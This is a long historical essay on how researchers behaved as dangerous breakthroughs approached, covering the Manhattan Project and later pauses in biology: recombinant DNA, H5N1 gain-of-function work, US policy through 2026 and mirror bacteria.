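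Before the jump, estimates of how hard it would be to build a bomb fell. Fear of Germany alone does not explain the jump, because American scientists had felt it throughout. In 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need 13 tons of uranium or more. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two German exiles in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of one rare form of uranium might be enough. The British MAUD report of July 1941 put the requirements at 10 kilograms and a plant costing $20 million. The head of the American committee filed the report away, and its conclusions reached the right people only after a physicist flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

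A meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 confirmed that a bomb was feasible, though difficult. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of the project's computing, the government's uranium committee recommended a full commitment on the grounds that the weapon could win the war. The plants eventually cost more than 40 times the British estimate. Officials might have hesitated longer if they had known that, so the low estimate may have contributed to the rush to build the bomb.

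### A similar forecast in Germany

By April 1942, German physicists had shown that a small reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before the Americans did. In June, Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, to discuss what to do next. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years and would come too late to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and labour, so it did not start a full programme.

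Early in 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the American reactor work in Chicago, had drawn up a schedule for producing a bomb by January 1945, about three years away. The German and American forecasts were therefore similar, but the Germans needed weapons that would decide the war sooner, while the Americans could wait. In this case, how near the breakthrough seemed mattered only in relation to how long the war would last.

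The comparison is rough, because the United States also had a larger economy, factories safe from bombing and many of the scientists whom Hitler had driven out. Still, Germany could have paid for a serious attempt at a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on theirs.

The Americans did not know any of this. Ord is surprised by how little the Allies spied on a programme they feared so much. Late in 1942, when their own first reactor worked, American scientists worried that Germany might have had one for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were studying how to make such poisons themselves. They worked out which substances would be easiest to produce and most likely to stay in the body, then decided that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

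This case fits poorly with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which disaster is least likely when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. Ignorance of a rival led careful people to start on a second weapon. But Ord also thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known the true state of the American one in 1942.

### Checking whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

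At the Berkeley meeting, Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything yet seen on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse, release more heat and cause further fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, reported this to Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to accept any chance of ending humanity. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced even Teller that the atmosphere could not ignite.

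The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959, gave a different account. As retold in Nautilus, he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives her figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

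In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe about it. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He answered through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did give her the figure and thought a risk of this size was just about acceptable in wartime.

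A three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent calculates that, by the standards governments apply to radiation, the risk of such a catastrophe should be no more than about one in a thousand trillion a year.

The fullest surviving calculation is in report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. Even then, the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have reached them. They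 still mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for further work.

Ord praises the physicists for checking whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere but criticises the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking wanted the bomb to work. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos physicists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would not react. It did, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay replying to this criticism, treats the calculations as evidence of care and notes that by the time of the first test Bethe was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite.

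Bethe's certainty is convincing for the reactions he knew about. But the physicists behind the Castle Bravo test left a reaction out of their calculations, and pessimistic assumptions about known reactions cannot guard against that mistake. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the first atomic test, wrote that the light lasted so long he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

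The check also took only a few theorists a short time, three years before there was a bomb to test. The episode shows that people in a hurry will investigate a catastrophic risk when doing so does not slow them down.

### Building a reactor in a city

The first reactor involved a choice between safety and time. Compton had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute held up construction in the autumn of 1942. Fermi suggested building it in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium, in a city of more than three million people, and Compton agreed. Compton wrote in his memoirs that he did not ask the university's president, who would have had to refuse.

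Fermi took other precautions. He had calculated how the reactor should behave, and on 2 December he had a colleague pull out the last control rod in steps while he compared the readings with his predictions. One man stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and three others waited above with a liquid that would absorb neutrons. A small share of the neutrons from fission appear only after some seconds, so a reactor just past the threshold speeds up slowly enough for people to react. Fermi's reactor had no radiation shield or cooling system, and he ran it at half a watt.

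Arthur Compton let his team build the first reactor in Chicago instead of in the Argonne Forest, outside the city. He kept the precautions that took little time but gave up distance from the population, the one precaution that would have worked if the calculations had been wrong. An important reason was his fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, since he believed that a delay of weeks might matter. Early in 1943 the team took the reactor apart and rebuilt it in the forest.

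### When the rival disappeared

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. He later recalled telling an American officer how good it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. By his account, the officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

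Many scientists had joined the project because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. If only that fear had kept them working, they should now have slowed down or left. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did leave. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* and *Retrospective*, an obituary by John Holdren in the journal *Science*, both call him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

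Rotblat had suspected for months that the Germans could not keep up. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed in case they found a shortcut, and left after learning late in 1944 that they had given up long before. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash peace movement, quotes his account of the thick file that security officers had compiled to show that he was a spy. They also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

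Few people at Los Alamos knew what Alsos had found, so secrecy may explain why the others stayed, but for at most the five or six months before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Everyone knew about the surrender, and the scientists still did not leave.

The war with Japan explains more of the decision to carry on, particularly among those in charge. Minutes from May 1943 show the project's Military Policy Committee already discussing the Japanese fleet as a first target, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. By then, their plans did not depend on a German bomb. The prospect of a long invasion gave the scientists a real reason to continue, though most had given a different reason for joining.

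Concern about the Soviet Union mattered to some officials. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. This concern probably kept few scientists at work, since those who thought hardest about the Soviet Union tended to fear an arms race and want an agreement.

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed on the project, and in a 1985 memoir he reported that the most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right and meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others mentioned the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral doubts. Rotblat disagreed with these colleagues and was writing forty years later, but few people were better placed to ask them.

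Momentum is harder to observe, but the budget gives some idea of it. The project spent about half its money in 1944 alone, and two-thirds of the total went on building its facilities. By that winter, stopping would have saved relatively little money and thrown away the result. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb. Byrnes's reasoning resembles the reluctance to abandon nearly finished projects that psychologists have found in experiments.

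The evidence does not show exactly how much each of these motives mattered, but it does show that a sprint started by fear of a rival can continue without that fear. In the spring of 1945 a construction crew of 200 worked at the test site for 30 days in a row, took a short break and then worked another 30. One reason for hurrying had even grown stronger, because the planners wanted a bomb before the war ended and each Allied victory left them less time.

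### Doubts in Chicago

Some scientists did become more cautious as the bomb neared completion, but about using it rather than developing it. In June 1945 a committee in Compton's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent a report to the War Department. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons and set off an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, reluctantly advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

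In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, a phrase that could be read to include bombing a city. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, but the petition never reached him.

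Los Alamos produced nothing comparable before Hiroshima, probably because its scientists were busier than Chicago's. The expected date can't explain the difference, because both laboratories were working on the same bomb and expected it at about the same time. Chicago had designed the reactors that made plutonium, and its main task was done by late 1944. Its scientists had time to write about the future, and some had begun to do so that autumn. Los Alamos was struggling until the last week to make its plutonium bomb work.

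Leadership also mattered. Szilard worked in Chicago, while at Los Alamos Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating the petition. When the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilisation, Oppenheimer argued that they should finish it so that the world would know what it faced. The government had also told scientists in 1941 to leave policy alone, which Ord considers a large mistake, but that instruction applied in both Chicago and Los Alamos.

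Within weeks of Hiroshima, scientists at Los Alamos formed their own association to campaign for international control. This fits the idea that they had been too busy to campaign earlier, though the destruction of two cities would have changed some minds anyway. The people who called for restraint in the summer of 1945 had mostly finished their part of the project and were not those nearest to the breakthrough.

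### A test with a deadline

The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides at once. The method was so new that most scientists insisted on a full test, known as Trinity. They wanted to be sure the bomb would go off, and they did not want a dud to give Japan the plutonium. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes the preparations from the laboratory's records.

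Groves ordered the test for 16 July because Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the United States had a bomb. The schedule left little slack. There were too few sound blocks of explosive for both the test bomb and a trial copy. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, spent most of a night drilling into faulty blocks with a dental drill and filling the air pockets, a job he did himself because he did not want to ask anyone else to. The trial copy, fired two days before the test, at first seemed to show that the real bomb would fail.

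Safety planning was serious by the standards of the day. In May the scientists had blown up 100 tons of ordinary explosive laced with radioactive material to see how it would spread. For the test itself, they had 144 soldiers with vehicles ready to evacuate people nearby. But two days before the test, the project's doctors recorded that they had "raised" the safe limit to a peak of 15 roentgens an hour and allowed a total of 75 roentgens over two weeks. American nuclear workers today are allowed about 5 a year.

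It rained before the test, which was planned for 4:00 in the morning. Firing then would have heavily contaminated the surrounding area, because rain would bring radioactive dust down in concentrated patches. If Groves and Oppenheimer had postponed the test to another day, Truman would have entered the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. They kept the date but waited until 5:30, when the forecaster thought the weather "possible but not ideal". The delay made the test safer but less secret, because more people would be awake to see the flash.

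The fallout from the Trinity test was worse than Oppenheimer had expected. Three weeks earlier he had written that nobody outside the controlled area would receive a measurable dose. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away, above the evacuation limit. The team thought the area was uninhabited, but the next day they found the Ratliffs, a couple and their young grandson, living about a mile from the canyon. The project's doctor, Louis Hempelmann, estimated their dose at 49 roentgens over six weeks and decided against moving them.

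The monitors had trouble communicating, and one told others that the work was a waste of time. Hempelmann said decades later that they had been "just damn lucky". In 2020 the National Cancer Institute judged the doses too uncertain for a firm estimate of how many cancers the test caused.

The pressure to go ahead with the test in poor weather came from a diplomatic deadline, much like the deadlines drug reviewers face. The belief that the bomb was nearly ready cannot by itself explain the decision, since the bomb would have been just as ready on 20 July. But a developer that expects success soon may be more willing to accept such a deadline, because for the first time it looks possible to meet.

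### Two deaths after the war

Two of the men who monitored radiation while colleagues assembled the Trinity bomb died within a year, after accidents in experiments with plutonium. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core and died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He had removed the spacers meant to keep two halves of a metal shell apart and was using a screwdriver instead. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

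Both accidents happened after the race to build the first bomb had ended, although people sometimes blame the deaths on the wartime rush. Japan had announced its surrender a week before the first accident, and the second came nine months after the first. Slotin also knew exactly how Daghlian had died. Some pressure remained because the laboratory was preparing for new tests in the Pacific, and both men may have been following habits they had learned when speed mattered more. Familiarity with the danger, or pride in handling it, would explain the accidents equally well. Two deaths are too few to show whether the laboratory was more or less careful after the war.

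### Lessons drawn from the bomb

Belfield compares the Manhattan Project to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles but it had only four. In both cases, he argues, able and well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology to beat a rival who was not rushing to build it. He advises making sure that a race exists before joining it and being wary when officials insist on secrecy. He also advises scientists to remember that no crash programme can succeed without them. He suggests that the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* estimates that without the project they would have arrived several years later, and predicts that several countries would then have built them at about the same time.

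Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had picked two races that turned out to be imaginary. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build a bomb, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a warning and had not tried to measure how common such errors are. He accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start in 1939, given what they knew, but thinks the more interesting failure is that they did not stop later, when they had better information.

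That failure limits how much Ord's first piece of advice could achieve. He suggests that some scientists might have quit if they had known that Germany had dropped its programme in 1942. They found out in 1944 and 1945, and one left. More might have left in 1942, when most of the money was unspent and the bomb was three years away. If so, accurate news about a rival is most useful early, before there are other reasons to continue a project.

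By common estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in developing its atomic bomb. Even Los Alamos could not keep its main ideas secret for long, so Ord warns AI developers against racing ahead in the hope of using their lead for safety work at the end, since the lead may be gone by then.

He also warns, with good reason, against relying too heavily on this one case. The bomb was a weapon, and most of the people it harmed were its intended targets, unlike the people harmed when a company accidentally makes an unsafe product. The state paid for everything, so nobody at Los Alamos stood to lose customers or investors. The scientists' recollections are also less reliable because most of them described their motives after Hiroshima, when they had something to justify or regret.

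The war is the biggest obstacle to isolating the effect of expecting success soon. As the bomb neared completion, Germany was collapsing, the fighting in the Pacific was growing bloodier and the alliance with Stalin was weakening. These events could also have changed the developers' behaviour, and we have no similar peacetime project for comparison.

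## Pauses and their ends in biology

Biologists have argued over dangerous research in peacetime, and several times they have stopped the research. In the 1970s they worried that moving genes between species might create new diseases. In the 2010s they disagreed about experiments that made bird flu better able to spread between mammals. Since 2024 some have campaigned against building mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural ones.

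| | How near the capability was | Who stopped | How long the pause lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Just achieved | Scientists | Seven months, longer for the riskiest work | Safety rules |
| Bird-flu transmission, 2012 | Just achieved | 39 flu researchers | One year | The researchers' own announcement |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Already achieved | The US government | Three years | A new review system |
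| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Already achieved | The US government | Still in force when new rules came out in July 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Ten to 30 years away | Scientists and some funders | Continuing | Nothing yet |

In all of these cases except mirror bacteria, people stopped only after somebody had shown that the work was possible. Most of the cases are therefore better evidence of what scientists do just after a breakthrough than of what they do as one approaches.

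### The letter of 1974 and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He meant to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After he lectured on this work at a summer school in Sicily, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg also asked Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, about a controversial proposed experiment, but Crick had no comment, according to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object. Berg went on to join the two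 pieces of DNA but did not put them into bacteria.

Berg's restraint was enough only while few others could do the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, using plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside a bacterium. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would either make bacteria resistant to antibiotics they could not already resist, or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes, although few people stood to gain more from the new method.

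As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause. It left most biological research unrestricted, and because it applied to everyone, a team that stopped had little reason to fear that a rival would publish first.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions, under which experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. *Trust in Science* describes the outcome as a refinement and partial lifting of the ban. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines. It began to relax them within a few years because the experiments had made nobody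 ill. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) now proposes to replace the guidelines after nearly half a century.

Some critics thought the scientists were mainly protecting themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped reveal the structure of DNA, compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade.

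This view has some merit. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and Cobb thinks the discussion suffered from the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against such weapons. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill, and several participants remembered opposition to strict rules weakening at that point. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. Biologists also had reason to expect outside interference. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* uses press coverage from the early 1970s to show that the term "genetic engineering" already had negative connotations.

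But Berg had put off his own experiment three years before the letter, when the public knew nothing about it. The letter also attracted publicity that a purely self-interested group might have preferred to avoid. The scientists probably had both motives. Worry about disease explains why they stopped, and self-protection helps to explain why the pause was short and why they kept control of it. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

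A team at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke the new rules. In 1977, while competing with a team at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, it used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The San Francisco team said that it later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach was small, but it came when both the team and a strong rival were close to a valuable result.

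### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories set out to learn which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both made altered viruses that spread among ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. This is gain-of-function research in the disputed sense, meaning experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm.

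Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. In December an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that both journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of an approved, publicly funded project after the scientists had submitted them.

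In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed that for 60 days they would not make any more H5N1 strains that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with the ones they had. The pause was meant to give everyone time to discuss the issue. It disrupted Fouchier and Kawaoka's work less than it might have, because their main experiments were already finished. In the spring the advisory board reviewed revised versions of their papers and changed its mind, and both had appeared in full by the end of June.

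*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the researchers still extended the pause by almost eight months, after which three leading members of the group called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for doing so and others were close. In January 2013 the original 39 researchers and one other declared the pause over, though laboratories that depended on American money had to wait for new funding rules.

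The pause lasted six times as long as planned, but the people who started it decided when to end it. They ended it after governments had reviewed their safety rules, not because anyone had found that the viruses were less dangerous than they had seemed.

### An approaching pandemic as a reason to hurry

The researchers' main argument for continuing was that a virus able to spread between people might evolve naturally first. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature* in early 2012 that the H5N1 viruses already circulating in birds were a threat and that studying how they might spread was urgent. The mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* observes that this could mean H5N1 was already evolving the ability to spread between people. If so, health officials might miss the warning signs during a year's delay in the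 research.

Here the nearness of the threat speeds up research, much as fear of a German bomb did in 1939. Concern about the threat had also helped to fund the research. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, NIH increased its spending on flu from $196 million in the 2006 financial year to $261 million in 2007 because officials had become more worried about a pandemic, and about H5N1 in particular. The World Health Organization was uneasy about the two experiments but expected that such studies could continue under suitable conditions.

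The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch became the best-known critic. In 2014 he and Alison Galvani estimated the risk of accidents from the record of American high-security laboratories, which had about two infections among workers per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. If an infected worker had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, the ten laboratories would have about a 2% chance of causing one.

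Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory was much safer and would cause a pandemic, on average, less than once in 33 billion years. He got this figure by multiplying the protection from many separate precautions, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets. That works only if the precautions fail independently, and a single mistake, such as sending out a live sample labelled as dead, can get past most of them at once. Lipsitch's figure probably overstates the risk at Fouchier's laboratory, because it comes from laboratories with less elaborate precautions. Even so, an observed rate seems a better guide than one too low for anyone to check.

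Research that risks an accident can still be worth doing if it would save enough lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic in the next ten years, and a 2% chance that the experiments cause an equally bad one. The experiments would have to reduce the expected deaths from the natural pandemic by a fifth to break even. If the chance of a natural pandemic were 40%, a reduction of a twentieth would be enough. The case for research that would reduce deaths is therefore stronger when a natural pandemic is more likely to come soon.

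Lipsitch and other critics doubted that identifying mutations that help bird viruses spread between people would help much. The same mutation can have different effects in different strains, so finding it in a chicken does not reliably show that a virus is about to spread between people. Health officials collected too few samples, and often analysed them too late, to act on such a warning. Vaccine makers would need the strain that was actually spreading. The critics wanted the money to go to safer work, such as vaccines that protect against many strains. Supporters answer that health agencies have since used these mutations to help judge which bird viruses deserve most attention, which is a modest benefit.

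Another problem with the argument from urgency is that it depends on when a pandemic will come. If one is months away, experiments that may lead to better vaccines in ten years will come too late, and the money would do more good in vaccine factories. If it is decades away, a year's pause to improve safety would do little harm. The argument is most convincing for a threat in between, but its supporters gave no date. A virus could start to spread at any time, so the same reasoning could justify refusing a pause in any year. The next pandemic, which began in 2019, came from a coronavirus.

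### American rules since 2014

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency admitted sending out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Although none of this involved gain-of-function experiments, in October the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or easier to spread through the air, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

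The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects before paying for them. Agreeing on this procedure had taken three years. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and Lipsitch, among others, objected that it worked in secret.

After Covid-19, many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and American politicians argued about whether NIH had paid for risky work there. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that brought more pathogens under review and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump, whose White House had just endorsed the laboratory theory, signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than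 14 months, so this temporary pause also lasted far longer than planned.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bars federal money for experiments with any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. It covers any biological agent, instead of relying on lists of pathogens as earlier rules did. An independent body must review projects that might produce such an outcome, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded experiments or research entirely on computers, unless the computer work involves a country or institution that the government distrusts.

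The review body normally has 90 days, but it should take no more than 30 if the research is necessary for responding to a declared health emergency or critical to national security. The potential benefits must also exceed the risks. The argument that a pandemic is approaching therefore applies more narrowly than it did in 2012, because someone must first declare an emergency and reviewers must still examine the project.

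The 2025 suspensions remain in force until agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body is working. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

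Scientists disagree about the new rules. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that they would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. According to Huxiu, Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter regulation for years, thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. A pause that covers research on slow-spreading, treatable diseases may do some harm to public health without doing much to prevent a pandemic.

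No new forecast of what scientists would soon be able to do prompted any of the changes to gain-of-function rules. Accidents prompted the 2014 pause, which ended once a review procedure was finished. The 2024 policy followed a pandemic and the dispute over its origin, and the 2025 order followed a change of president. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the latest policy as fulfilling a pledge he made at his confirmation hearing. The only part of the policy that concerns an ability nobody yet has is a footnote adding the creation of mirror organisms to the banned work.

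### Organisms nobody can build yet

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. On its own, it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms might be unable to fight it or eat it because the molecules they use to do so are shaped to fit the usual forms.

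In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argued that these bacteria could slip past the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread across the world like an invasive species. Scientists could make them dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, or somebody else could remove the safeguard.

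They judged that the ability to build mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, and chemists cannot make all the mirror molecules a cell would need. But chemists can already make large mirror proteins, and other researchers are making progress with synthetic cells. Combining the two would open the way to a mirror bacterium.

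Adamala and colleagues asked funders to refuse any project that aims to create mirror organisms. They also wanted a ban on making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, so that anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium would face several slow and expensive steps. They did not want to restrict work on single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines.

Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design and build such cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers,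 funders and policymakers had signed a statement against mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the meeting there on recombinant DNA.

Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several US funders then ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one. The American funding ban followed in July.

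Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, disputes the danger. He told Scientific American in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones, and he doubted that there was much point in raising the alarm so early. The evidence that immune systems would miss mirror bacteria is thin, partly because some of the sugars that help immune systems recognise invaders occur naturally in both mirror-image forms. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted by Ireland, thinks scientists could test this without building anything dangerous. Having a decade or more leaves time for such tests, which is one reason to raise the alarm early.

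### Did distance make restraint cheaper?

Mirror bacteria are the only case here in which scientists stopped before the breakthrough, and they seem to have lost little by stopping. No company sells anything that depends on such bacteria, and nobody was close to building one. The scientists gave up a long-term ambition but could still work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had laboratories set up for the work that critics wanted to stop.

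The long distance is only one explanation, though. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where several of the signatories work, points out that chemists can already make mirror molecules for medical use without mirror bacteria. Giving up mirror bacteria would therefore sacrifice fairly little even if they were only a year away. They also protect nobody from an approaching danger, so nobody can argue, as the flu researchers did, that a pause would leave people exposed. And the possible disaster is worse than anything most scientists feared from recombinant DNA. Separating the effect of distance from these other reasons would require a technology that was equally far off but promised large benefits.

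A danger can also be easy to ignore when it seems far off. Ireland notes that a group of scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Yet 27 years later the National Science Foundation was still funding work towards them. According to The New York Times, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped to raise the alarm, had wondered vaguely about the risk but took it seriously only as making mirror cells began to look possible. So a nearer breakthrough did make some scientists more careful, as one of the two opposed views of developers predicts. They became more careful early, when mirror bacteria had gone from a curiosity to something people might build in ten to 30 years, and before anyone had much to lose by stopping.

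Nobody has yet tested whether this restraint would survive a much shorter forecast. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) still gave a range of ten to 30 years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, advises starting now on laws and treaties because these take years. But a RAND researcher told Ireland that many of the officials and scientists RAND consulted felt it was too early to act.

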